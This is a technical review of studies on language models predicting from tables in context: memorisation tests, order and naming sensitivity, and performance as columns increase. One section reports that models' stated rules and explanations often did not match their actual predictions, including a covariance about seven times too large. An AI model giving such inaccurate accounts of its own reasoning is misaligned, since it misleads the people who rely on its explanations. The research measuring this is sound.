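Passing a completion test is strong evidence of memorisation, but failing one is only weak evidence against it. Silvestri and colleagues ran all four tests on six open models. None of the models could complete the census table, although it is so widely used that it was probably in their training data. On the iris data, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly, while Qwen-14B completed only one.

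To find weaker signs of memorisation, Silvestri and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with five options. Some questions hid part of a row and asked for the missing values, and others asked which of five complete rows was real. They repeated the questions on altered copies of each dataset. For one copy, they drew the values in each column independently, which kept the typical values but broke the links between columns. A model that did well on the original but not on this copy must have used some information about those links.

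Silvestri and colleagues found contamination in four of eight datasets. However, they counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing, which is a weak test. Someone who had never seen the Titanic passenger list could still guess that a first-class passenger paid a high fare. Silvestri and colleagues accept that beating random guessing is weaker evidence than also beating baselines based on how common each value is. But those baselines don't account for the link between ticket class and fare either, so general knowledge could still explain some of the positive results.

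### Withholding the labels

In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different probe, for classification. They removed all rows of one class from the examples and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify rows from that class. For instance, the model might see labelled examples of two iris species and then have to label flowers of the third. A conventional classifier can only answer with labels from its examples, so all eight baselines scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the original labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast cancer datasets, and to a large extent for wine and banknotes. It did so without column names, as the headings were only numbers.

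Garnelo and Czarnecki regard this as direct evidence of memorisation and exclude the four datasets from their main analysis. They reason that any method that learns only from the prompt must score zero. This is true of the baselines, but a language model can write a label that isn't in the examples.

The instructions in the main experiment specified that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. If the probe used the same instructions, a model could infer the label 1 for the new flowers, because they looked unlike all the examples and the examples had only the labels 0 and 2. This inference would work best when the classes are easy to tell apart, as they are in these four datasets.

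Memorisation is still a plausible explanation, especially for iris, which older models could reproduce from memory. A simple control would be to run the probe on newly generated data with clearly separated classes. If Claude Opus 4.6 also recovered the missing labels there, the probe would not be measuring memorisation alone.

A numeric version can't simply hold back a range of targets. If the prompt left out flat 4, the only one that costs more than 400,000 euros, linear regression would still predict its price of 435 exactly from the other four. The test has to remove the pattern from the examples:

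1. Leave out the column names, so that knowledge of the subject is of little use.
2. Shuffle the targets among the example rows, so that the features no longer predict them.
3. Ask for the targets of other rows from the same dataset.
4. Measure how well the answers correlate with the true targets, and count exact matches.
5. Repeat the test on a table published after the model's training.

A method that learns only from the prompt should have an average correlation of about zero over many shuffles. The new table shows how much correlation a model can achieve without having seen the data. Exact matches are the clearest sign of memory, because a model is unlikely to guess a price such as 304,950 euros to the last digit. A negative result does not prove that the dataset was new to the model, because the model might follow the shuffled examples even if it remembered the true values.

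### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search a model's training data for the test rows, but few developers publish that data. One exception is Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained further on about 4 million tables. Its developers published the training data and reported that, with few examples, the model was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and TabPFN.

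Gorla and Puduppully re-examined 165 of the test datasets. For numeric targets, Tabula-8B chooses which of four ranges, or quartiles, contains the true value, rather than writing a number. Its median gain in accuracy over always choosing the most common answer was 32.6 percentage points on numeric targets, 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −0.3 on questions with several categories. The apparent success therefore came mostly from numeric prediction, and 11 of the 20 best results were for share prices and similar financial series.

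These price datasets were poor tests, partly because the training data contained the answers, as with Bitcoin. The features also included an adjusted closing price that was often nearly identical to the closing price, so a model could copy the answer from the prompt without learning or remembering anything.

To see what the training on tables had added, Gorla and Puduppully trained another copy of Llama 3 on general instructions and 10,000 quartile questions from 20 other datasets. Both models received four examples per prompt. The table shows their average gains, in percentage points, over always giving the most common answer.

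| Datasets | Number | Tabula-8B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and other financial data | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| All others | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Tabula-8B's advantage disappears outside finance. This is consistent with memorisation, although Tabula-8B may also have been better at copying the adjusted price. The comparison model also had some exposure to tables, since its quartile questions came from them. Still, the result leaves little support for the claim that training on millions of tables taught Tabula-8B to predict numbers in general. The gains of less than 7 points also show that neither model learned much from four examples when the answer wasn't easily available.

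Removing duplicate rows from the training data would not fully rule out memorisation. In one test, the model had to give the weekday of exercise sessions from data that included the date. Gorla and Puduppully found none of the sessions in the training data, but found 844 records in unrelated tables that contained both 30 November 2021 and "Tuesday". The model could have remembered the weekday instead of calculating it.

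The search covered only the datasets with the best results, so we can't conclude that the others were clean. Tabula-8B is also a small model trained specifically on tables, so we can't use its contamination to estimate how much data larger general-purpose models have memorised.

### Datasets newer than the model

A model can't have memorised data that first became public after its training. Ma and colleagues looked up the training cutoff of each of their five language models, using the release date for Qwen3.5-397B because it had no documented cutoff. That date, 16 February 2026, was the latest of the five, and six of their 20 datasets came out after it.

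Three of these contain July 2026 laboratory measurements of the stiffness of 3D-printed parts, the hardness of 3D-printed parts, and the hydrogen absorbed by nuclear graphite. The other three contain June 2026 records of bike-share trips in Jersey City and Chicago and of bus journeys in New York. The laboratory data are the stricter test because the models' training data may include older records from the transport services. The table gives the median R² with 100 examples.

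| Method | All 20 datasets | Six new datasets | Three new laboratory datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.930 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.805 | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| TabPFN | 0.908 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| XGBoost | 0.865 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.821 |

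If memory had inflated the language models' scores, those scores should have fallen more than the baselines' did on new data. R² averaged about 0.025 lower on the six new datasets for both groups. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had a clear lead on the laboratory data, although TabPFN had the lowest percentage error there (5.2%, against 5.8% and 5.9%). With so few datasets, a small effect of memory could go unnoticed. The stiffness and hardness measurements come from the same source, so the laboratory data provide only two independent tests.

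Memorised data could matter more when the prompt has few examples, which is when the language models had their largest advantage. But with five examples, the models' median lead in R² over the three best baselines was 0.33 on the six new datasets and 0.26 on the other 14, calculated from Ma and colleagues' results for each dataset. The lead ranged from none on the Chicago bike data to 0.61 on the graphite data.

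Most of the other 14 datasets were probably new to the models too. Eleven had never been public, and two sets of tooth measurements came out in October 2025, after the documented cutoffs of four of the five models. Only the molecular energy dataset was public before all the cutoffs, and the language models did worse than the baselines on it. Ma and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out contamination for these 14 datasets, and some of the individual measurements could have appeared in earlier publications.

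Their rescaling experiment, described earlier, is further evidence that the predictions do not come from recalled rows. Rescaling by secret factors makes a memorised row hard to recognise and its original target wrong, yet the column names still improved predictions.

These results partly conflict with *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on language models and specialised models. Rezaee concludes that where direct tests exist, apparent equality between the two comes from contamination, unequal information or calculation outside the language model. Unequal information does explain much of the language models' lead with five examples, because they could use the column names and TabPFN could not. But contamination is unlikely to explain results on data that wasn't yet public.

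The evidence that models predict rather than recall is weaker in studies that used older public tables. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus mostly lost to gradient boosting on the five public datasets of Vacareanu and colleagues, so any memory of those tables can't have helped much. Nafar and colleagues had no newer data for comparison, so some of the benefits they found from column names could come from the models' memory of the datasets rather than their knowledge of insurance or cars.

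## Changes to the data's wording that should not matter

The same table can be written as many different prompts. A task-irrelevant variation is a change in how the data are written that does not alter the prediction problem, such as listing the five flats in another order.

Most such changes can't affect linear regression. For the flats, it looks for the three numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that minimise

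sum over all flats of (price − b₀ − b₁ × area − b₂ × age)²

The feature names don't appear in this formula, so renaming "floor area" to "X0" changes nothing. A sum has the same value in any order, so the order of the rows and columns doesn't matter either. For example, the new flat costs 305 whether we calculate 40 + 4 × 70 − 15 or 40 − 15 + 4 × 70. Random forests and some other standard methods use random numbers, so reordering the data can change their predictions slightly, much as a different random seed would.

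Changes to names, order or punctuation can alter a language model's predictions, because all three are part of its input. Liu and colleagues tested five kinds of task-irrelevant variation and concluded that language models lack "even the basic level of robustness" needed for fitting data.

### Accuracy before any change

They generated data from a linear rule with ten features:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀ + noise

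The coefficients lay between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features followed a normal distribution in one version and, in the other, an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. The prompts labelled the features X0 to X9 and described each row in a sentence. GPT-4o-mini received 10, 20 or 500 examples and predicted 1,000 new rows with greedy decoding. The table gives the MAE.

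| Method | Normal features | Exponential features |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 20 examples | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, 4,000 rows | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Random forest, 4,000 rows | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Linear regression, 4,000 rows | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The noise alone causes an average error of about 0.08, so linear regression did as well as any method could. GPT-4o-mini learned something from the examples, but its error was about ten times that of linear regression.

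The comparison is unfair with ten examples, because ten rows can't determine ten coefficients and a constant. TabPFN, tested on similar exponential data, had an average MAE of 1.05 with ten examples, no better than GPT-4o-mini. With 500 examples, TabPFN's error fell to 0.10, and linear regression would have come very close to 0.08. GPT-4o-mini barely improved with the extra examples.

### How much the error changed

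Liu and colleagues define sensitivity as the relative change in the average error:

sensitivity = |MAE before − MAE after| / MAE before

Reversing the order of ten examples with exponential features raised the MAE from 0.8749 to 1.4803, a sensitivity of 69% (0.6054 / 0.8749). The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal features** | | | |
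| New feature names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Columns shuffled | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 digits after the decimal point, not 15 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| JSON (a data format) instead of sentences | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| Examples reversed | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% |
| **Exponential features** | | | |
| New feature names | 82.1% | 39.7% | 5.8% |
| Columns shuffled | 1.4% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Examples reversed | 69.2% | 32.0% | 2.0% |

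The largest change, 82%, came from renaming "X0" to "First_Variable", "X1" to "Second_Variable" and so on. The formula doesn't show whether the error rose or fell, but a fall of 82% would mean an error of 0.16, which is implausible with ten examples. The error therefore almost certainly rose to about 1.59, the same as always guessing the mean, so the renaming erased what the model had gained from the examples.

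Liu and colleagues see no clear pattern across these settings, but reversing the order of the examples mattered less in both versions as the number of examples grew. Each figure comes from one dataset and one particular change, so another shuffle or another set of names could give quite different results.

Chance doesn't explain the changes in the predictions. OpenAI's models can answer identical prompts differently even with greedy decoding, so Liu and colleagues ran every set-up twice. For each new row, they compared the gap between the predictions from two identical runs with the gap between the predictions from the original and changed prompts. In every in-context setting, changing the prompt moved the predictions significantly further than repeating it did.

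This test also reveals a weakness in the sensitivity formula, which compares average errors and can miss changes in single predictions. Suppose two flats both cost 305. The model predicts 295 and 315 with one prompt, and 315 and 295 with another. Both predictions moved by 20, but the MAE is 10 each time, so the sensitivity is zero. Something similar probably happened when the columns were reordered in a prompt with 20 normal examples. The MAE changed by only 0.1%, although individual predictions moved more than they did between identical runs.

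The researchers added a sentence after the reversed examples saying that the examples were in no particular order, but this didn't solve the problem.

| Exponential features | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reversed | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Reversed, with the extra sentence | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The sentence helped somewhat with 10 and 20 examples but raised the error with 500. A fairer test would add it to the original prompt too, since the sentence itself may change the predictions.

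Llama-3-8B was much steadier. Its MAE was 0.79 with ten exponential examples and 0.68 with 20, and none of the changes moved either figure by more than 10%. Renaming the features, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, changed Llama's error by less than 3%. The Llama prompts presented each example as a separate exchange in a conversation instead of putting them all in one long list, which might explain part of the difference.

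### Uneven attention and its causes

To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues examined attention in Llama-3-8B. Attention scores are the weights a transformer uses when it computes sums over earlier tokens. For each example, they added up the scores from the prediction's tokens to the example's tokens, then divided by the number of tokens in the prediction.

The scores were U-shaped, higher for the first and last examples than for those in the middle. Within each example, the first and last features also scored higher than the others. The pattern persisted with 20 examples and after shuffling the columns, so it depends on position and not on particular rows or features. If flat 1 has more influence on the answer when it comes first, reversing the list will change the prediction.

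This explanation is plausible, but attention scores can't prove it. A high score means a token has a large weight in the sum, but it doesn't indicate how the token changes the answer. As Liu and colleagues mention, language models often give high scores to the first tokens of a prompt even when those tokens carry no meaning. The U-shape was also observed in Llama-3-8B, while the largest changes in error occurred in GPT-4o-mini, whose attention scores OpenAI doesn't make available. A column with a low score can also still be readable. When Garnelo and Czarnecki hid the answer in one of 60 columns, the model could still find and copy it.

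Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested whether predictions depend on the order of examples because of position numbers, which tell a transformer where each token stands in the prompt. They kept the weights and text of Qwen2.5-7B the same but restarted the numbering at the beginning of every example, which removed much of the information about which example came first. In a simple prediction task where order was irrelevant, the variance of the predictions across orders fell about 21-fold. Predictions became only slightly less accurate, with average log loss rising from 0.616 to 0.636.

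So position numbers cause much of the order effect, at least in that model and task. They are also useful when order matters. In a second task, where the answer depended on which example came first, the same intervention raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order usually matters in text, so a model trained on text benefits from using it.

### Newer models

The closest evidence from 2026 models comes from classification. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, on ten datasets. Their original prompts gave each row as a bare list of values, with a description of the features. Rewriting the row as sentences, JSON or another format changed 12% to 21% of each model's answers, and changing the column order changed 15% to 23%. For the open models, changing the format altered about ten times as many answers as resending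 the identical prompt.

Overall performance changed much less, by under one point for some models and up to seven for others. Most of the changed answers were borderline cases, which were right about as often as wrong. These percentages don't translate directly to regression, because a small shift in a model's probabilities can turn a "yes" into a "no" but might only change a price estimate from 305 to 306.

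Zhang and colleagues also rearranged 16 examples or changed their format, which altered 7% to 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers and 14% of GPT-6 Luna's. Repeating the same prompt changed about as many of GPT-6 Luna's answers, so there is no clear evidence that rearranging or reformatting the examples affected that model. They didn't test new column names, the change with the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini.

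*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to regression because its labels form a scale. Ten models rated the sentiment of film-review sentences from 1 to 5, using 25 examples in four different orders. The rating changed at least once for 10% of sentences with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18% with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 33% with Llama 4 Maverick.

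Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than order. Wang and colleagues attribute them all to order because they used greedy decoding, but commercial models can vary between identical greedy runs, as GPT-4o-mini did. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because two identical runs of that model agreed on every sentence even with random sampling.

Reordering can also make answers worse. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about small tables and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Randomly shuffling both rows and columns lowered the score of Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, from 0.47 to 0.33 on one set of questions. Reversing the columns generally lowered scores more than reversing the rows, perhaps because it changes the order of tokens within every row.

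*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) found a smaller effect. In prompts for text classification and linear regression, the loss's standard deviation across orders was only about 11% of its average. Order effects therefore seem to persist in newer models, but nothing in these studies suggests that changes of 69% or 82% are typical.

### Averaging over orders

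One remedy is to send the same examples in several orders and average the predictions. The average squared error of the separate predictions equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, by the same algebra that showed the mean to be the best answer for squared error. Averaging the predictions removes the variance term. Suppose two orders give 295 and 325 for the new flat, which costs 305. The squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The mean prediction is 310, with a squared error of 25. The difference of 225 is the variance, since each prediction is 15 away from 310. Chlon and colleagues prove a similar result for averaged probabilities and log loss.

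Averaging predictions across orders is guaranteed only to do at least as well as a single order does on average, so it can do worse than the best order. In the experiment with ten reversed examples, averaging the predictions from both orders would have given an MAE of at most (0.8749 + 1.4803) / 2 = 1.18. That avoids the risk of getting the reversed order's 1.48, but it could still be worse than the original order's 0.87.

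The measured benefits of averaging over orders are small. Chlon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities over 16 orders on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, which lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and hardly changed accuracy. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order, and averaging can't correct an error that all orders share. When Wang and colleagues averaged over two orders with Qwen3-8B, accuracy and MAE stayed about the same.

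Averaging predictions over different orders may help more in regression when the order has a large effect, as it did for GPT-4o-mini with few examples. However, each order requires a separate prediction, and averaging removes the dependence on order completely only if it covers every order, of which ten examples have 3,628,800. With randomly chosen orders, the remaining variation shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so averaging over 16 leaves about a quarter of the variation.

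Sorting the rows and columns by a fixed rule before writing the prompt takes less computation and also gives consistent answers. The same table then always produces the same prompt, however the user arranged it. One such rule, sorting examples by their distance from the new row, reduced Mixtral's error. But the model is still sensitive to order, so a different rule could give a different prediction. Reusing the best order from one dataset on others is also unlikely to work, because *Order Matters* (2025) found that good orders rarely carried over between datasets.

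Zhang and colleagues combined the answers from five formats, which improved the performance score of six of their seven models by 2.0 to 6.4 points. Most of the gain came from no longer relying on the bare list of values, the weakest format for those six. The best single format did about as well as all five together, so it may be enough to test a few formats on rows with known targets and use the best one.

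Developers can also change the model. *PEARL* (2025) trains language models to cope with unfavourable orders, and this training often improved their worst-case performance on language tasks by more than 10%. *Set-LLM* (2025) removes the usual position numbers and redesigns attention so that the order of the inputs provably can't affect the output. Neither option is available to someone using a commercial chatbot.

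### Whether the models lack basic competence

Liu and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that gives a different sum when the same numbers are entered in a different order. People would distrust such a calculator even if the differences were small. They argue that a model that can't tell relevant from irrelevant information similarly lacks basic competence at fitting data.

Requiring perfect consistency would also rule out TabPFN. Reordering the data or rounding the numbers changed its error by 0.2% to 3%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN adds a learned signal for each column's position, so column order can affect its output, while its design makes row order irrelevant. The small changes after reordering the rows may be numerical noise, because rounding at the tenth decimal place had a similar effect. TabPFN can clearly fit data,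 since its MAE with 4,000 rows was 0.088, close to linear regression's 0.079, so perfect consistency is too strict a test of competence.

The size of the changes is more informative, and accuracy limits how large they can be. If two prompts give predictions a and b for a true value y, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − y| + |b − y|

If a model has an MAE of 0.08 on both prompts, its two sets of predictions can differ by at most 0.16 on average. GPT-4o-mini's errors of around 0.9 allowed irrelevant details to change its predictions by much more. Its high sensitivity is therefore partly due to its poor accuracy.

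The strongest evidence for the researchers' conclusion is the result with 500 examples. Ten examples leave the rule undetermined, so any method has to rely on something besides the data. With 500, the data almost fully determine the rule, yet GPT-4o-mini still had an MAE of 0.93 on normal features, and new names changed that error by 29%, so it had clearly not inferred the rule.

That conclusion doesn't extend to language models in general. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B are small models from 2024, and Claude 3 Opus came close to linear regression on a simpler problem in which only one of three features mattered. A model can also depend somewhat on order and still predict well. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 examples with one feature and compared its probabilities for the next digit with those of Bayesian linear regression. The expected digits from the model and the regression had a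 correlation of 0.988 with one feature and 0.965 with two.

Renaming is a special case, because a name is irrelevant only if it carries no meaning. Switching between "X0" and "First_Variable" should make no difference, since neither describes the data. But replacing "floor area" with "X0" removes information, and in tests by Ma and colleagues, correct names greatly improved predictions from five examples. A model could pass a robustness test by ignoring names altogether, so a good test has to treat the two cases separately, for example by also comparing one set of neutral codes with another, as *Beyond Correctness* does. For the flats, changing "floor area" to "living space" should barely change the prediction, while swapping the labels "floor area" and "age" should change it a great deal.

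## Tables with many columns

The flats have two features, and most of the formulas in the earlier tests had no more than four. Real tables often have dozens. Researchers disagree about whether a language model that handles two features can also handle thirty.

The strongest evidence of failure comes from Garnelo and Czarnecki, who tested Claude Opus 4.6 on classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient has Parkinson's disease. Some of their findings may carry over to regression, because a model has to read the rows and combine the columns in the same way for both. The scores carry over less well, because a predicted class is either right or wrong, while a price estimate can be slightly off and still be useful. Garnelo works for a company that develops a model for tables, which is a reason to look closely at the study's design.

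### Five possible causes

Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 tables. They removed four that the model seemed to have memorised and four on which no conventional method beat guessing the most common class. The other 11 had 4 to 60 columns. The model received each table in one message, with four fifths of the rows (120 to 552 rows) as labelled examples, and classified the rest in one reply, without tools.

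Accuracy is scaled so that 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best of eight conventional methods on the original table. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.42 on the original tables. The researchers then tested five possible reasons for this low score.

| Possible cause | Test | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | About 0.4 even with no overlap |
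| The text format hides the columns | Add the correct answer as a column | Nearly perfect with up to 60 columns |
| The numbers are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| There are too many rows to classify at once | Split the new rows among 1, 2 or 4 calls | 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
| There are too many columns | Mix the columns to form a narrower or wider table | Lower scores with more columns |

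The experiment varied the overlap between two classes by moving all the rows of one class along the line through the two classes' centres. Every conventional method succeeded once the classes were fully apart. As the classes moved apart, the language model's score rose only about a quarter as fast as that of logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for predicting classes. Overlap is therefore not the main problem. The result is also consistent with the number of columns being the problem, because the line can run diagonally across many columns, and a model may then have to combine them to detect the gap.

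In the format test, the model had to identify the column that matched the labels and copy its values for the new rows. It could read a single column in a wide table, but copying one value is much easier than combining thirty.

The rounding test rules out long decimals as the cause, but not every effect of tokenisation, since even a short number can take several tokens. The fourth test is also limited, because none of the tests used calls with just one label. Even in the smallest tables, which had 30 new rows, a quarter of the rows meant seven or eight labels per call.

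### Changing the number of columns

A comparison between one table with 6 columns and another with 60 would prove little, because the tables also differ in subject, size and noise. Garnelo and Czarnecki instead changed the width of the same table by random projection, which replaces the columns with random weighted sums of them. For the flats, four new columns might be

A = 0.5 × area + 0.2 × age
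B = 0.1 × area + 0.9 × age
C = 0.8 × area + 0.4 × age
D = 0.3 × area + 0.7 × age

| Flat | Area | Age | A | B | C | D | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 52 | 36 | 210 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 42 | 17 | 68 | 31 | 350 |
| 3 | 65 | 20 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 60 | 33.5 | 280 |
| New | 70 | 15 | 38 | 20.5 | 62 | 31.5 | ? |

The table is now twice as wide but contains the same information. A and B are enough to recover the original columns:

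area = (0.9A − 0.2B) / 0.43
age = (0.5B − 0.1A) / 0.43

The price rule becomes approximately 40 + 8.60A − 3.02B, and linear regression on the new columns still gives 305.

Random projection can also make a table narrower, for example by replacing 60 columns with 16 weighted sums of them. This loses some information, but rows that were close together usually stay close together. Reducing the table to one or two columns loses much more information.

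The researchers tested each of the 11 tables with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to its original number of columns. All eight conventional methods stayed level or improved as columns were added. The language model's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, or about 0.27 between 2 and 32 columns. With 16 or more columns, on most tables it did no better than always guessing the most common class.

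A second experiment used 20 artificial tasks with two columns each, such as two interlocking spirals, and widened them to as many as 64 columns. Again, only the language model got worse. This experiment is cleaner because widening a two-column table loses no information. Any two of the new columns would usually have been enough, as A and B are for the flats, so the model could have done about as well as before by using two columns and ignoring the rest.

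Widening a table also makes the prompt longer. In this experiment on the 11 tables, the longest prompts had about 103,000 tokens. Garnelo and Czarnecki argue that the copying test limits how much of the decline could be due to length, since the model still copied perfectly from wide tables. But copying doesn't require comparing a new row with hundreds of examples spread over a long prompt. A study could separate the effects of width and length by removing rows as columns are added, so that the prompt stays the same length, and using the conventional methods to measure how much the missing rows matter.

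### Which methods the predictions resemble

Garnelo and Czarnecki returned to the 20 two-column tasks to see how the model makes its predictions when it does well. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points, and the model classified 400 points on a grid, 100 at a time. They repeated this with the grid points in ten different orders and took the most common answer for each point.

They then compared the answers with those of 252 versions of conventional methods. The best match was a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel, which gave the same answer for 91.6% of the points. Copying the label of the nearest example matched on 91.0%. Both methods rely on the distance between points, as do the best matches for another language model, Qwen3-235B.

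Most grid points lie well inside one class, where any reasonable classifier gives the same answer, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages. But that ranking may not hold for regression, since Claude 3 Opus, an older model in the same family, beat nearest neighbours in most of the tests by Vacareanu and colleagues.

On the wider tables, no method came close to matching the language model's predictions. The best agreed with the model on 64.8% of rows, and the top 30 were all between 64.0% and 64.8%. A classifier that was always right would have agreed with the model about as often, since the model's accuracy on the 11 tables was 64.3%.

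The researchers tested whether the model uses a conventional method but guesses more often as the table gets wider. They replaced some of each method's predictions with the most common class, with a probability that depended on the number of columns. Even with the best settings for each method, this raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

These results don't rule out every kind of guessing. On the two-column tasks, taking the most common of ten answers removed much of the randomness, but on the wider tables each prediction came from a single reply at a temperature of 1. If the model often gives different answers to the same prompt, no fixed method could match its predictions closely. The paper doesn't report how often that happens.

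### Stated rules and actual predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked the model to explain its rule. For each of the 20 two-column tasks, the model received 160 labelled points, classified 40 more, and described its rule in words and as a formula.

| Predictions | Stated rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the data | Fits the data | 6 |
| Largely fit the data | Does not fit | 4 |
| Do not fit | Does not fit | 10 |

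The stated rule was therefore wrong in 14 of 20 tasks. The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its actual calculation, because the model predicted well and the wrong rule would not have. In the other ten, the model might have followed the wrong rule it described. The researchers could have checked this by applying each formula to the 40 points and comparing the results with the model's answers, but they used the formulas only to draw boundaries.

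Explanations of numeric predictions can be just as unreliable. In the Friedman example described earlier, Claude 3 Opus made a good prediction, but the equation it gave doesn't produce that prediction. Vacareanu and colleagues checked the steps of the explanation.

| Quantity | In the explanation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first feature | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| Variance of the first feature | 729.9 | 729.4 |
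| Mean of the target | 385.2 | 374.0 |
| Covariance of the first feature and the target | 18,959 | 2,516 |
| Result of the final equation | 436.6 | 4,070.7 |

The model's figures for single columns were close, but the covariance, which measures how two columns vary together, was more than seven times too large. One explanation from a 2024 model is weak evidence, but Claude Opus 4.6 also read single columns easily and did badly when it had to combine many.

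### Regression with more columns

Few regression studies deliberately vary the number of features, and none shows a similar collapse. Nafar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B one, two or three features. With 100 examples and unnamed features, each added feature either reduced the error or left it close to its lowest level. The language models also gained more from extra features than ridge regression and a random forest did. Nafar and colleagues suspect contamination, because the gains didn't match how important each feature was. Three columns are also too few to reveal the problem that Claude Opus 4.6 had with 16.

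Vacareanu and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus on tables with up to ten columns. With up to three columns, it ranked lower on linear formulas when more than one column affected the target. When five of ten columns affected the target, it still beat gradient boosting and random forests but lost to linear regression. When three of the ten did, it lost to both tree methods. They describe its overall performance with ten columns as similar to its performance with three columns, two of which affected the target. In these tests, the number of useful columns seems to have mattered more than the total number.

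The problem gets harder for any method as the number of useful columns grows, because there is more to learn from the same examples. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on linear functions. The models did about equally well with three and five inputs but clearly worse with ten. Yet the network that Garg and colleagues trained handled 20 inputs almost perfectly when it had enough examples, so transformers can combine many columns if trained to.

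Akata and colleagues found no difference in error between one and four inputs. This is weak evidence about tables with many columns, both for the reason given earlier and because four columns are still few.

Ma and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general collapse. Their datasets had up to 30 features, and with 100 examples the language models' median accuracy was about as high as that of the best conventional methods. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model that did so badly at classification, matched TabPFN, so a difference in the models' ability is unlikely to explain the conflict. But a median over 20 datasets can hide failures on the widest ones, and Ma and colleagues call their datasets relatively low-dimensional.

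### Why the results differ

Column names explain little of the conflict. The classification tables already had numbers as headings before random projection, so the projection did not remove any names. Ma and colleagues found that names made little difference with 100 examples, and the classification prompts all had at least 120.

**How the information is spread across columns** could explain more. In many real tables, a few columns contain most of the useful information. In the insurance data of Nafar and colleagues, for example, one feature was by far the most important. A model can do well on such a table, however wide, by finding those columns and ignoring the rest. Random projection prevents this by mixing every original column into every new one. This explanation fits the results of Vacareanu and colleagues and the copying test, where one column contained the whole answer. But it doesn't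 explain the failure on the widened two-column tasks, because any two of those columns would have been enough.

The existing experiments could test this explanation further. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the model on the original tables and on random mixtures with the same number of columns. If mixing is the problem, the model should score higher on the wide tables in their original form than on their mixtures.

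The effect of the **type of target** is harder to judge. A score of 0 on the classification tables can hide some real learning. If 75% of patients are ill, a model that correctly identifies ten healthy patients but calls ten ill ones healthy scores the same as one that calls everyone ill. A measure of numeric error might reflect this partial learning. But numeric targets are not generally easier, since Dinh and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models classified well even with hundreds of features but did poorly at regression with many. Wide classification is also evidently possible without fine-tuning. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that large enough models could classify rows with many unnamed numeric features from examples alone, which smaller models could not do.

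The number of predictions per call also differs. The regression studies by Ma et al., Vacareanu et al. and Akata et al. asked for one prediction at a time. Cutting the number of labels per call from as many as 138 to a quarter of that made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, so cutting it to one probably wouldn't help much, but nobody has tested this.

Garnelo and Czarnecki positioned the labels differently from the regression studies, but they don't test whether this matters. They put the features in one file and the labels in another, without row numbers, so the model had to match the 137th example to the 137th line of the other file to find its label. In the regression studies, each target came right after its features. A wider table puts more tokens between one row and the next, which could make the rows harder to count. Small models showed a similar weakness in the lookup tests described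 earlier, where they often chose the wrong row when a tall table was written column by column.

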